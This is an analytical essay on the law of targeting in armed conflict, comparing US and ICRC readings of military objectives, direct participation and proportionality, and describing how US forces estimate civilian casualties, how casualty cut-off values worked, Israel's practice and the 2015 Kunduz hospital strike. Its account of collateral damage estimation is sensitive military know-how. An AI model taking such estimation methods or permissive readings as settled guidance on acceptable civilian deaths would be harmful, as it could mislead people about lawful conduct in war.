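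The situations concern two fictional neighbors, Tanaka and Gregoria, who are fighting over a border region. Tanaka is also fighting the Gregorian People's Front, an armed group that holds the eastern part of a Tanakan city. Each situation includes a paragraph or more of intelligence, so it is much more detailed than the two-line scenarios that Blank, Corn and Jensen objected to in 2015. (Blank and Jensen both took part in the workshop.) Because everyone worked from the same intelligence, most of the remaining disagreement was about what the rules mean.

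### A refinery, an economist and a money changer

In the third situation, the Front has seized some oil and gas refineries and sells the oil on the black market. About 70% of the proceeds pay for military operations and the other 30% for civilian purposes.

The Front used to send money through banks directly to its fighters, until sanctions interfered. Joseph Lawrence, an economist who sympathizes with the cause but has never formally joined the Front, then planned a replacement. The proceeds now go into a central treasury, which budgets them for military or civilian use. James Johnson, who runs an exchange house, handles some of the payments. The Front pays a broker in another city, and the broker tells Johnson to hand the same amount to the Front's members. Johnson knows what the money is for, but he also moves money for many other people.

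The refineries are lawful targets only if they contribute effectively to military action. The United States takes "military action" to mean the general prosecution of the war, so it counts objects that sustain the enemy's ability to fight as contributing to it. It relied on that reading when it bombed oil wells, refineries and tanker trucks held by Islamic State. The ICRC and some states and scholars disagree. The ICRC considers an object that only earns revenue for the war too remote from the fighting.

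Schmitt considers the refineries an easy case if their fuel or its proceeds went straight to fighting units, as the proceeds once did. The case is hard because the proceeds now go to the treasury. This change in Lawrence's bookkeeping may have given the refineries a legal protection they previously lacked, even though the money still buys the same rockets.

Under the US reading, Lawrence himself is a lawful target because he does the work of an army's comptroller, which makes him a member of the Front in function if not in name. Under the ICRC's reading, a person can be attacked as a member only if he has a "continuous combat function", meaning that his regular role is to take part in the fighting. Lawrence has no such role, so Tanaka could attack him only if he did something else that amounted to direct participation, such as joining the fighting.

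Johnson's case is harder to decide. Nobody treats him as a member of the Front. Under the US approach, he might be taking a direct part in hostilities, depending on how often he pays the Front, how near he is to its operations and how soon the money is used. Under the ICRC's approach, he is not, because the link between his payments and any harm to Tanaka is too weak.

| | US reading | ICRC reading |
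|---|---|---|
| Refineries | May be attacked, because they sustain the war | Protected, because revenue is too remote from the fighting |
| Lawrence, the economist | May be attacked at any time, as a functional member | Protected unless he takes a direct part in hostilities |
| Johnson, the money changer | Possibly a direct participant; if so, open to attack until he stops for good or for a long period | Protected; even if he were a participant, open to attack only while preparing or making the payments |

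Two lawyers who agree on all the facts but read the rules differently would therefore give opposite answers about the refineries and Lawrence, and perhaps about Johnson. Anyone who knows which reading a lawyer follows can predict that lawyer's verdict on Lawrence, whereas nobody could have predicted a particular expert's number in the scatter that De Wijze and colleagues found.

The difference also affects proportionality judgments. Suppose Tanaka finds the Front's military commander at dinner with Lawrence and Johnson, with a hired cook in the kitchen. Everyone agrees the commander is a lawful target. A lawyer who follows the ICRC's reading expects the strike to kill three civilians. A lawyer who follows the US reading expects it to kill one or two, and counts Lawrence's death as part of the military advantage.

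### Membership and the 2009 guidance

The ICRC's position on Lawrence and Johnson comes from its *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, published in 2009 after several years of meetings with legal experts. Under the guidance, a civilian's act counts as direct participation only if it meets three conditions. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. The harm must follow directly from the act, or from a coordinated operation that the act is an integral part of. And the act must be designed to support one side against the other.

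The meetings ended without agreement. Some experts asked the ICRC to remove their names from the final text because they feared readers would assume that everyone listed supported it, and the ICRC published the guidance without naming any participants. So although the most influential document on direct participation came out of a large expert process, it isn't evidence of what most of those experts thought.

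Schmitt was one of its public critics, and in 2010 he criticized its treatment of human shields. His views may have affected his summary of a group's general approach fourteen years later, although he gives the ICRC's position wherever it would change the answer.

An army's cooks and accountants are combatants, and the enemy may attack them even while they sleep. The US manual extends similar treatment to members of armed groups, partly because a group can give any of them a combat role at any time. Otherwise the Front's comptroller would be safer from attack than Tanaka's. But soldiers wear uniforms and appear on a payroll, while members of armed groups often do neither. The broader the test of membership, the more harm civilians will suffer from mistaken guesses about who belongs. Israel shares the US position, and a majority of the workshop endorsed it.

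In another situation, a food company's civilian staff load trucks at night with supplies for the Front, and four of the Front's members help them. On the US reading, Tanaka may attack the four members but not the civilians doing the same work. On the ICRC's reading, the civilians are protected, and so are the four members unless they also have a combat function. The civilian loaders and truck drivers are not direct participants in hostilities on either reading, though Schmitt adds that one could argue otherwise if the drivers delivered food to places where fighters were eating it straight away.

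The two readings sometimes give the same result for different reasons. In another situation, about fifty civilians block a bridge so that Tanaka's troops can't seize it. Most workshop participants thought that every voluntary human shield takes a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC thinks it depends on what the shields do, but it accepts that people who physically obstruct an attacker are taking part. Both readings therefore exclude the fifty from the proportionality assessment. If the civilians had only gathered at a target in the hope that Tanaka would not bomb it, the ICRC would count all fifty in the assessment, while most participants would count none.

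### What goes on the civilian side of the scale

Lawyers who agree on the target can still disagree about which harms to weigh against it. In the last situation, the Front makes improvised bombs in the basement of a disused textile warehouse, five meters from the city's largest hospital. Some of the patients may be wounded fighters. The law forbids attacking them directly, but the United States leaves the enemy's military wounded out of the proportionality assessment and requires only feasible precautions to reduce the risk to them, while the ICRC includes them in the assessment. If thirty wounded fighters lay in the nearest ward, an adviser following the ICRC's position would add up to thirty people to the expected harm, and an adviser following the US position would add none.

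The water and sewage systems run beneath the same building, so an attack could make people ill long after the explosion. Gisel's most detailed record of expert disagreement concerns this kind of knock-on harm. At the 2016 meeting in Quebec, the experts considered an enemy command post in the middle of a city, where a direct attack would be disproportionate. A power station on the outskirts supplies the post as well as the city's homes, hospitals and water treatment plant.

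The experts generally agreed that an attacker must count the effects of a power cut on the hospital and on drinking water, since these could kill people. They disagreed about other effects. Some would include damage to the sewers or to refrigerated food. Some thought the loss of heating mattered where people might freeze, while a couple warned against exaggerating the effects of power cuts. One expert would exclude the loss of air conditioning, even in a country as hot as Iraq.

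These answers reflected a disagreement about how far along the causal chain to count civilian harm. One expert would count only harm the attack causes in a single step, and a few would count only short-term harm. Several others replied that the Protocol requires the military advantage to be "direct" but puts no such limit on the civilian harm. For them, the question was what the commander could foresee. One expert tested the limits of foreseeability with the example of a ship sunk in the Strait of Hormuz. The price of oil rises, poor countries cut their bread subsidies, and some of their people die of malnutrition. The expert did not think a commander had to consider those deaths.

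The experts also disagreed about whether an attacker can count on its own later repairs when estimating civilian harm. Suppose the attacker expects to capture the city within days and has the engineers to restore the power. A few experts would let it lower its estimate if that expectation was reasonable and held in good faith. Most would not, because the advance might fail or the attacker might change its mind after the strike. This disagreement could easily decide a case, since a hospital with a week's fuel for its generators may lose no patients if the power comes back on the sixth day and many if it doesn't.

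The United States and the ICRC are closer than their wording suggests. As Schmitt points out, neither excludes indirect harm altogether. The United States leaves out harms it considers remote, because they are hard to predict, while the ICRC requires attackers to count those that are reasonably foreseeable. Two advisers applying these different tests could count the same harm for the hospital but disagree about how much to count for the sewers.

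The two panels lean in opposite directions on whether an attacker must count damage to the civilian parts of a building used partly for military purposes. In one scenario, Colonel Knight, a Tanakan brigade commander, runs her operations from an apartment in a four-storey residential building. Under what Schmitt calls the prevailing view, the whole building becomes a military objective, so damage to the other apartments does not count as civilian harm, even if the attacker could hit hers alone. Most workshop participants took that view of a shared airport terminal, but a minority would treat the rest of the structure as civilian if the attacker knows which part to hit and can hit only that part. Most of the Quebec experts thought the attacker had to weigh the loss of the civilian apartments whether or not the whole building was a military objective. Only one is recorded as considering that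 loss irrelevant in itself.

In one hypothetical, Knight is at home, her neighbors are all at work, and a strike would destroy fifteen families' homes. Under the prevailing view at the Naval War College, the civilian damage to the building counts as zero, while most of the Quebec panel would have weighed the loss of fifteen homes. The most likely reason for this reversal is the panels' different membership. The Quebec experts came from 16 countries, and fewer of them advised armed forces for a living. But this is an inference, because the panels also met years apart and considered differently worded cases.

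### How much doubt bars an attack

The Protocol requires attackers to presume civilian status in case of doubt, but Schmitt finds no fixed threshold for how much doubt triggers the presumption. In one workshop case, a reliable tip gives a 30% chance that General Bryce, the head of the Front's military wing, will spend the night in a particular garage. Schmitt considers it "arguably" reasonable to treat the garage as a military objective because Bryce is such a valuable target.

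This conclusion is striking because the building probably has no general in it. A garage is normally a civilian object, and a lawyer who thinks that presumption holds until military use is more likely than not would protect this one. The two lawyers agree that the chance the general is there is 30%, but disagree about whether a target's value can lower the certainty required to attack it. If it can, they will need to decide how much a given value lowers it, and nobody on the panel proposed an answer.

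A second example is less dramatic and probably more typical. Tanaka's army has been taking over government offices, and newspapers report that the social services ministry's buildings in the city have closed. Soldiers outside two of the buildings turn away a Gregorian informant, and police arrest him at the third. The workshop concluded that a reasonable commander "could" find that the army was using all three buildings, although the evidence on the third was weaker. Under that wording, an equally reasonable commander could decide to spare the third building.

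Official positions on doubt also change. Until July 2023, the Pentagon's manual stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. The presumption it has since adopted matters most when a commander has no information about a person and must then presume he is a civilian. It matters less for the ministry's third building, where a commander has some evidence and must judge whether it is enough. Under the British manual, the rule on doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops.

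The Pentagon had made a similar revision before. Under the manual's 2015 edition, harm to workers in a munitions factory would not make an attack on the factory disproportionate. The experts in Quebec rejected that position in June 2016, and by December the Pentagon had amended the manual to require commanders to weigh harm to the workers. An American adviser following the manual could therefore have given opposite answers about such an attack in 2015 and 2017, although the treaties had not changed.

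### Two legal cultures, and a change inside one of them

These questions are logically separate, since a lawyer could allow attacks on refineries and still count wounded fighters. Yet the US answers mostly leave the attacker more freedom than the ICRC's do, which suggests that something more general shapes both.

In *Military Necessity and the Cultures of Military Law* (2013), David Luban, a philosopher and law professor at Georgetown University, explains the disagreement by describing two communities of lawyers who read the same treaties. Military lawyers start from military necessity and assume that any legal limit has to accommodate it. Humanitarian lawyers start from human dignity and human rights. Military lawyers tend to call the field the law of armed conflict, while humanitarian lawyers tend to call it international humanitarian law. On Luban's account, they disagree about particular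 rules and also about which sources and methods could settle the argument, so each can regard the other's best authority as irrelevant.

In the Naval War College analysis, Schmitt cites the ICRC's study of customary law throughout, but only to illustrate the ICRC's positions, and he cautions that some states object to parts of it. The United States sent the ICRC a formal response to the study in 2006. A humanitarian lawyer who cites the study to an American judge advocate may therefore make no progress in the argument.

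Luban's division explains lawyers' answers about the refinery better than their answers about the apartment building. Knowing a lawyer's culture helps predict the answer but doesn't guarantee it. Some participants in a workshop full of military lawyers and their close colleagues took the more protective view of shared buildings, and serving officers also sat on the Quebec panel.

Cultures also change, and Modirzadeh's *Violent, Vicious, and Fast* (2025) describes a group of US military lawyers preparing for large-scale war against an enemy such as China. She drew on military publications and conversations with current and former legal advisers from the United States and its partners. Her study shows what these lawyers argue, but not how many of their colleagues agree.

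The lawyers Modirzadeh describes believe that two decades of counterterrorism taught American officers to mistake policy for law. Against weaker enemies, with control of the air and lawyers on hand, commanders could work within limits that the law did not require. In a war with China, they would have less intelligence, broken communications and far less time. These lawyers therefore want to reduce the targeting rules to a minimal core and train officers to act on it without hesitation. One text she quotes goes further and suggests training commanders to concentrate on military necessity, without constantly balancing it against an "amorphous" idea of humanity.

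They do not propose to abandon the law, and Modirzadeh thinks they act in good faith. She declines to decide whether their reading is correct, but concludes that it would permit significantly more death and destruction than those of the ICRC and many other states.

Her most revealing example is a training story written by two US Army generals and a lieutenant colonel. A Major Casey must decide whether to strike what look like apartment buildings that probably hold high-priority enemy weapons. The strike could kill tens of civilians, or as many as a hundred. He can't reach his lawyer, and headquarters has been out of contact for four hours. He works through the legal principles and concludes that the deaths would not be excessive, but he hesitates because he remembers the criticism of American strikes in Afghanistan. The three officers regard his hesitation as the problem to fix.

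In the story, the strike has already been judged lawful. In Quebec, one expert had found no clear answer about the al-Baghdadi strike, even though it was expected to kill far fewer civilians. The comparison is loose, since destroying major weapons in a war for survival may be worth more than killing one leader. Still, if officers learn from cases like Casey's, American advisers may come to agree more with one another and less with everyone else.

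### Hard cases and polite summaries

One objection to all this evidence is that panels choose hard cases. Schmitt calls the workshop's issues complex, and the organizers in Quebec deliberately chose types of harm whose relevance might be controversial. Organizers have little reason to bring together experts from 16 countries to discuss easy questions, such as whether a tank in an empty field is a military objective. On this view, the number of splits in such a report is a poor guide to how often lawyers disagree about everyday targeting.

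The objection is right about frequency, since even these hand-picked situations contain plenty of easy points. Schmitt reports no dispute about whether a dedicated military terminal, a drone store or a tunnel that fighters use can be a military objective, or about whether Tanaka may attack a fighter who is going through that tunnel to carry out an attack. The participants disagreed mostly about support roles, money, shared buildings and indirect harm. But the situations aren't exotic, since the drafters based them on ones that some of the participants had faced.

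The write-up of a panel tends to conceal dissent. Judges who disagree can publish their own opinions, but a workshop participant's dissent is usually reflected only in a phrase like "most participants". Schmitt names 15 participants besides himself. In a group of 16, "most" could describe a fifteen-to-one split, where two people chosen at random would agree 88% of the time, or a nine-to-seven split, where they would agree 48% of the time.

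Discussion can also push people toward agreement, especially when a respected colleague or a senior officer speaks first. In Quebec, the participants spoke on condition that nobody would attribute their remarks to them, which probably made them more candid. Without attribution, though, readers can't check whether the lone dissenter on one question was also the lone dissenter on the next. The participants could also comment on the report before publication, and people often use that opportunity to soften the wording.

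Both complaints can be true, because they concern different quantities. Choosing hard cases raises the share of questions that divide a panel, while summarizing by consensus hides some of the division on each question. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out. Panels are good evidence that competent lawyers split on a particular question and why they disagree, but poor evidence of how common such splits are. A future workshop could fix much of this with little effort by having all participants write down their answers before and after the discussion, then publishing both counts.

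It would also have to ask whether a given number of expected civilian deaths is excessive, which the Naval War College group did not reach. Schmitt repeatedly concludes that one side may attack a target "subject to" precautions and proportionality, and stops there. He does not report, for any of the eight situations, whether the group thought a specific number of expected civilian deaths was excessive.

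## Estimating civilian harm and military advantage

To judge whether a strike would kill too many civilians, a commander has to estimate how many it would kill and what destroying the target would achieve. The US armed forces train specialists to estimate civilian deaths using a detailed written method called collateral damage estimation. Commanders judge the target's value much less formally, from doctrine, experience and the campaign plan.

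The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes the method in about 140 pages. A later edition is classified, according to Defense Daily, so some details may have changed.

### From a circle on a map to a number

An analyst first confirms that somebody has positively identified the target and that the rules of engagement allow an attack on it. The analyst then draws a circle around the target, wide enough to cover the effects of almost any non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory. If the circle contains no homes, schools or other protected objects, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the analyst considers particular weapons and ways to limit their effects, such as a fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground, and draws a smaller circle. The method has five levels, and the analyst estimates the number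 of casualties only at the fifth.

A strike with a low estimate can still hurt people. At the first three levels, the circle ends where a person standing unprotected in the open has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. If fifty people stood just beyond the edge, the strike could seriously wound almost five of them on average and still count as low. The real risk is probably smaller, because the designers allow for aiming errors and round the distances up.

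The casualty estimate itself is simple arithmetic. Suppose that an apartment building with 10,000 square feet of floor space stands partly inside the circle, and that a reference table gives four people per 1,000 square feet at night. The analyst multiplies the affected floor area by that density, then by a casualty factor. For a guided bomb that explodes underground, the factor is 1 if the building reaches into the inner half of the circle and 0.25 if only the outer half touches it. Small differences in the inputs produce quite different forecasts:

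| What the analyst concludes | Affected area (sq ft) | People per 1,000 sq ft | Casualty factor | Estimated casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the building is affected, and it reaches the inner half | 3,000 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| 35% is affected, and it reaches the inner half | 3,500 | 4 | 1 | 14 |
| 30% is affected, all in the outer half | 3,000 | 4 | 0.25 | 3 |
| As in the first row, but half the residents have left | 3,000 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

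Two competent analysts could disagree about any of these inputs. They estimate the affected share of a building to the nearest 5%, and they may replace the table's density with a figure from more recent local intelligence. If the buildings near a target vary in strength, an analyst may assess them all as if they were the weakest one or assess each separately, and that choice can change the casualty estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require analysts to tell the commander which assumptions they used.

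The method also has rules about whom to count as a civilian. If a target serves both civilian and military purposes, or if civilians run it, analysts treat everyone inside as a civilian. They also count human shields as civilians if they don't know whether the shields are there voluntarily. These rules would make analysts agree about some of the cases that divided the Naval War College workshop, but only because the analysts would be following instructions.

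### What the forecast leaves out

The method assumes that weapons work as designed, so it makes no allowance for a bomb whose guidance fails. It leaves out passing cars, pedestrians and anyone else whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty. It also leaves out secondary explosions, because the designers found no consistent way to measure or predict them.

That last omission would matter to Adams and Baker, who disagreed about whether the rockets in the house would explode. An official estimate could not settle their disagreement. The commander would have to use judgment to account for the risk of an explosion, and might leave it out if the estimate looked complete.

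Some attacks skip the full process. Analysts do not have to produce an estimate for tank cannon, machine guns and many aircraft guns. When time is short, an air controller, a forward observer or the aircrew can make a simpler field estimate, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a "degraded mode" that can increase risk. The Field Artillery Association's *The Emergence of Armed Drones and Today's Collateral Damage Problem* adds that people who judge a weapon's timing and effects from a drone feed introduce further errors. Jones's figures on the campaign against Islamic State showed that such cases are common.

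The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell analysts and commanders not to treat the estimated values as "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data". They also state that the method neither adds to nor reduces anyone's legal obligations. CICDE (2014), the French forces' joint doctrine center, similarly presents its own method as a decision aid rather than a restrictive framework.

An estimate of civilian casualties cannot establish whether an attack is proportionate, because the rule weighs civilian harm against the expected military advantage. The same estimate of twelve casualties might be acceptable to stop a missile attack on a city but excessive to kill one lookout.

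### A number that decides who decides

For years, US forces used a casualty cut-off value to determine whether a local commander could approve a strike. If a strike was expected to cause more civilian casualties than this value, it needed approval from higher command. Under the 2015 instruction, such strikes went to the secretary of defense or the president for review, unless they had delegated the decision. The instruction's glossary counts injured people as casualties too, so a value of ten was stricter than press accounts of "ten deaths" suggest.

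The secretary or the president could set the value for each operation, and if they didn't, the regional commander could. They could make it lower than the law required, for instance because an allied government was sensitive about civilian deaths. For the same strike under the same law, a forecast of twelve casualties would therefore be "high" in a theater with a value of ten and "low" in one with a value of fifteen.

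Public accounts often blur the difference between a threshold for further approval and a legal limit. The National's *How Israel moved its own goalposts on civilian deaths in Gaza bombings* (2024) describes the US value as a limit on the deaths deemed acceptable, but also explains that a senior general could approve strikes above it. It reports a value of 30 for an expected attack on Osama bin Laden. An attack expected to kill more than 30 civilians therefore needed further approval, but exceeding the value did not make an attack unlawful, nor did staying below it make one lawful.

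According to The National, the United States used these values from 2001 to 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, regretted their end, telling Defense Daily that without such a value there is no "forcing mechanism" for a conversation about which casualties are acceptable. Using a value also carries a risk, because a busy staff may come to treat any forecast below it as already approved. But Holewinski's point is still sound as long as commanders ask whether the harm is excessive, which the 2015 instruction required them to do whatever the number.

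Cut-off values also make it harder to measure agreement from past strikes. Ten advisers working under a value of zero may all send a strike upward, and the same advisers may all let it through if headquarters raises the value to ten. Their records would show near-perfect agreement both times, with opposite results. An engineer who used those records as expert labels would train a machine to follow headquarters' policy at the time.

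### Checking forecasts against results

McNeal's 2011 legal study, *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation*, found that the U.S. process for estimating and limiting collateral damage dramatically reduces civilian harm when forces follow it, but that they can't always follow it in combat. He relied mainly on public documents that the government had filed in a lawsuit over targeted killing. He also reports that the process is designed to keep the probability of serious or lethal wounds below 10%. This is a target, and measuring the method's actual error would require comparing many forecasts with what happened on the ground.

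Civilian harm is hard to estimate because the US military often doesn't know what happened. Congress required an independent review of the military's civilian casualty procedures, which the RAND Corporation, a research organization, carried out. The resulting report, *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), draws on casualty assessments, strike data and interviews with more than 80 officials, planners, operators and aid workers. The team found that civilian harm is inherently hard to detect in air campaigns, especially when a bomb hits a building. Records were incomplete, and officials rejected some reports of deaths without consulting outside sources enough. In Army Times' *Pentagon's civilian casualty tracking a hot mess* (2022), McNerney described spreadsheets saved on various shared drives that staff pieced together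 only when somebody asked.

This could badly distort a check on the forecasts. According to the review, the Pentagon identified 58% of its 2015 to 2017 count of civilian casualties through outside reports. If the forecasts for those strikes had added up to exactly the Pentagon's eventual count, someone who checked them against the military's own reports alone would have found only 42% of that number and concluded that the method overestimates harm by a factor of 2.4. Outside groups' totals were often far higher than the Pentagon's, so even the full official count might be too low to test the forecasts fairly.

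The Pentagon maintains that its process is rigorous and that it regularly updates the method with data on weapons and strikes, Defense Daily reports. A critic quoted in another Defense Daily article wants the method recalibrated. Commanders give up strikes unnecessarily if it systematically forecasts too many casualties, and they approve strikes without accounting for all the civilians who will die if it forecasts too few. The Pentagon and the critic could both be right, since engineers can test a warhead's blast much more thoroughly than anyone can test a table of how many people are at home in Raqqa on a given night.

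Better blast models would fix only part of the problem. According to a footnote in the Joint Chiefs' instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022) reports a similar finding from RAND's separate review of the battle for Raqqa, that civilian harm resulted mainly from conditions on the ground and a lack of good intelligence. If a crew mistakes a family for fighters, the forecast of civilian deaths will omit them, however accurate the blast model. This is a failure of distinction, even though it looks like a bad casualty estimate.

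An average error also wouldn't show how much two analysts' estimates of the same strike differ. To measure that, several analysts would have to estimate the strike separately from the same images and intelligence. The school that teaches the US method could do this fairly easily, since its exams draw on a master file of questions. Students must score at least 80% on both a practical exam and a policy exam. Two graduates who each scored exactly 80% on the same questions could have agreed on as few as 60% of them, if they missed different questions. Exam questions have official answers, though, so even the actual rate of agreement would be of little use in predicting agreement on a real strike where nobody knows who is at home.

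### What a target is worth

Kevin Coble, a serving US Army judge advocate, describes in a 2025 essay for the Lieber Institute how commanders value a target. He imagines an enemy tank on a hilltop beside several civilian homes. If a US infantry battalion of about 1,000 soldiers is attacking, the tank can pin the soldiers down, so destroying it quickly offers a large military advantage. If the same battalion is spread out in hidden positions around a town it is defending, a tank that approaches slowly threatens it much less. The strike might therefore be proportionate in the attack but disproportionate in the defense, even if the expected harm to the people in the homes is the same.

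A lawyer therefore can't judge the strike from a photograph of the tank and the houses alone. The lawyer also needs to know what the battalion is trying to do, and the details of an operation, including what the commander relied on, are usually classified. Ben Saul, a legal scholar who was about to become a UN special rapporteur, complained to Newsweek that without information from inside the targeting process, it was difficult to know whether Israeli strikes in Gaza went beyond what the rules allow.

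Coble lists several other things that change a target's value. A bridge may matter little by itself but a lot if destroying it cuts off the enemy's front line from food and ammunition before a large attack. A mobile missile launcher is worth more in the next five minutes than in an hour, because it may fire or drive away. Staffs also have the least time to estimate civilian harm for targets like the launcher, so a commander may have the least reliable estimate when the military advantage is greatest.

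US doctrine also lets a commander value a strike as part of a whole operation, such as a dozen simultaneous strikes needed to cut the enemy's communications. An adviser who considered only the strike on one radio mast might find almost no military advantage in it. The commander and the adviser would disagree even if they accepted the same forecast of civilian deaths and gave those deaths equal weight.

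In Coble's last example, a drone is about to strike an enemy leader driving through the countryside when the leader stops and picks up a hitchhiker. Coble thinks a commander could find the hitchhiker's death not excessive, given the leader's importance and the chance that he won't be found again. But in a counterinsurgency, killing a civilian can help the enemy, so the commander might count the death as a reduction in military advantage as well as civilian harm.

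He doesn't suggest how many hitchhikers would change the answer. Two US essays that defend Israel's practice acknowledge this gap. The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting* and a text from JINSA, a pro-Israel security think tank, both argue that an enemy's value can vary substantially with his function. The JINSA text adds that "no manual" indicates how much civilian risk is reasonable for each type of target. Sulitzeanu-Kenan's team had hoped to get that figure from its experts. Doctrine helps a commander rank a headquarters above a truck, but it provides no common unit for comparing the value of a target with civilian lives.

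### Israel's position, and a discount for Iron Dome

Israel is a rare case where someone could have calculated part of the military advantage. In *The Tyranny of Context*, Schmitt and Merriam (2015) studied how Israeli forces select targets and interpret the law. Both had been military lawyers advising US forces, and Merriam was still serving. They interviewed senior Israeli commanders and legal advisers after the 2014 Gaza war and visited an operations center. They didn't assess whether individual attacks were lawful, and they acknowledge that readers might suspect a pro-Israeli bias. The study is therefore most useful as evidence of what Israeli officials said their rules were.

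Israel accepts the proportionality rule as worded in Additional Protocol I. Its officers told Schmitt and Merriam that they count harm to civilians in and near a target even when the enemy has deliberately placed weapons there. They also hold that an attack isn't excessive merely because the expected harm slightly outweighs the advantage. Schmitt and Merriam agree, and adopt Dinstein's view that "excessive" means the disproportion is not in doubt. That reading brings the ordinary rule close to the Rome Statute's criminal test of "clearly excessive" harm. A lawyer who keeps the two tests further apart would reject some borderline attacks that Schmitt and Merriam would allow.

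During the 2014 war, Israel's Iron Dome defense system intercepted 95% of the rockets heading for population centers. At that rate, a launcher that would otherwise land twenty rockets on a city would land only one on average. One could argue that destroying the launcher therefore brings far less military advantage, and that Israel is permitted to cause correspondingly less civilian harm in doing so.

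Every Israeli government legal adviser Schmitt and Merriam spoke to rejected that argument. The advisers replied that launchers have inherent military value, that a state shouldn't lose the right to attack because it has built good defenses, and that people don't become 95% less terrified. They also said they knew of no case in which a strike on a launcher had killed civilians, which Schmitt and Merriam could not confirm. Schmitt and Merriam accepted the first three points but still thought that better defenses would reduce the military advantage somewhat, though they didn't estimate by how much.

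This is one of the few published cases in which serving legal advisers all gave the same answer to a question about value. But they worked for one government, and the study doesn't report how many there were. Their agreement is consistent with De Wijze and colleagues' experiment, where nationality explained some of the differences between experts.

Schmitt and Merriam also disagreed with each other. When only one apartment in a building is military, Israel's lawyers don't count damage to the other apartments as civilian harm, a view that also prevailed at the Naval War College. One of the two Americans would count it if the attacker could feasibly hit the military apartment alone. They also disagreed about a pilot who stays at high altitude, beyond the reach of enemy missiles. Israel and one of the two count the safe return of the pilot and aircraft as part of the military advantage, which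 leaves room for more civilian harm. The other would consider the danger to the pilot mainly when judging whether a lower, more careful approach was feasible. The two had co-written the study after hearing the same officials, and both found Israel's position on the building reasonable, so neither disagreement arose because they didn't know the other side's arguments.

They found that protecting individual soldiers and civilians weighed heavily in Israeli assessments. The classified Hannibal Directive, for example, relaxed the rules of engagement when commanders were trying to stop the enemy from capturing a soldier. Israeli legal advisers insisted that proportionality still applied. The directive widened what commanders could do under policy, but the legal judgment still had to be made in each case.

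### Comparing armies' limits

Lattimer's *Assessing Israel's Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza* (2023) is the best-known attempt to compare armies' tolerance for civilian casualties. Lattimer, who directs the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights, examined Israel's strike on the Jabalia refugee camp on October 31, 2023, which killed at least 126 civilians according to Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*. He concluded that Israel's tolerance was "multiples greater" than the United States' had been in its war against Islamic State. He discussed the comparison with the battle of Mosul in an interview with Lawfare.

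The comparison is informative because both armies were bombing an enemy embedded in a crowded city. Planners who struck a densely populated camp very likely expected some civilian deaths. But Lattimer had to infer from a strike how many deaths Israel would accept, whereas a cut-off value is an order issued beforehand. The planners could have forecast far fewer deaths than occurred, or more. We also can't tell from one strike whether Israel accepted more deaths for the same military advantage or believed the advantage was greater, and the two explanations call for different criticism.

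Israel's defenders offer the explanation based on military advantage. The essay in The Cipher Brief responds to an article about a loosening of Israel's rules. It argues that the one high-casualty strike cited as a possible result was aimed at a Hamas commander, whose death could in good faith justify more civilian harm than an ordinary fighter's. That is a fair point about one strike, but it doesn't explain why Israel needed to loosen its rules generally, since a system that sends unusual cases to higher command can already approve a strike like this one.

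Critics argue that Israel's policy shifted risk onto civilians. A 2024 task force report published by Just Security cited media accounts, based on Israeli intelligence sources, of relaxed rules of engagement. War on the Rocks contrasts Israel's conduct with a US process that allows a strike only if the projected harm stays below an authorized threshold. But US commanders could raise that threshold or refer the strike to a higher authority, so both policies were adjustable. The United States set its threshold at 30 civilian casualties for bin Laden, but that figure doesn't show how much harm it usually tolerated.

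Later exchanges have mostly been about who the dead were. *Analysis on the rocks*, the Henry Jackson Society's rebuttal to a critic named Milburn, disputes the share of civilians among the dead, but not the overall scale of loss. BESA Center (2026), an Israeli research institute, also challenges the Gaza health ministry's data. It offers what it calls a speculative scenario for how manipulation skewed the recorded age and sex of the dead, and draws conclusions about plausible ratios of combatants to civilians killed.

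Even an agreed ratio wouldn't show either army's limit on civilian deaths. Suppose two air forces both require higher approval for strikes expected to kill more than five civilians. One bombs isolated depots and kills few civilians, while the other bombs apartment blocks, with four or five expected deaths each time, and kills hundreds. Their ratios would differ enormously even though they follow the same rule. To compare their legal judgment, researchers would need the forecasts each air force made before its strikes and the value it placed on each target, including for strikes it decided against.

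## Investigations of the same strike that reached different findings

Armies rarely publish the forecasts behind a strike. When a strike goes badly wrong, several bodies may investigate it, and some publish their findings. Unlike the experiments and workshops, these investigations deal with real decisions and deaths. But the investigators seldom have the same evidence and don't always ask the same question, so they may reach opposite findings without disagreeing about the law.

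### The hospital in Kunduz

The Taliban captured the Afghan city of Kunduz on September 28, 2015. In the early hours of October 3, as Afghan troops and US special forces fought to retake it, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital belonging to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), or Doctors Without Borders. MSF says the attack killed 42 people, including 14 of its staff.

US forces in Afghanistan carried out the fullest investigation. According to CENTCOM (2016), the US command for the region, three generals from outside Afghanistan led it, with more than a dozen specialists. The investigators visited the hospital, interviewed over 65 witnesses, including aircrew and hospital staff, and had full access to classified information. They concluded that the aircrew had mistaken the hospital for an insurgent-held compound about 400 meters away, and that nobody in the aircraft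 or the ground force knew the target was a hospital.

According to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, the hospital roughly matched the description of the intended target. MSF had given US officials the right coordinates, and the military had entered them on its no-strike list, but the crew had no ready access to the list during the strike. By its account, the crew opened fire at about 2:08 a.m., and MSF staff began alerting US officials at about 2:19. Their warnings passed through several headquarters before the special forces commander on the ground understood what was happening and stopped the attack at about 2:38.

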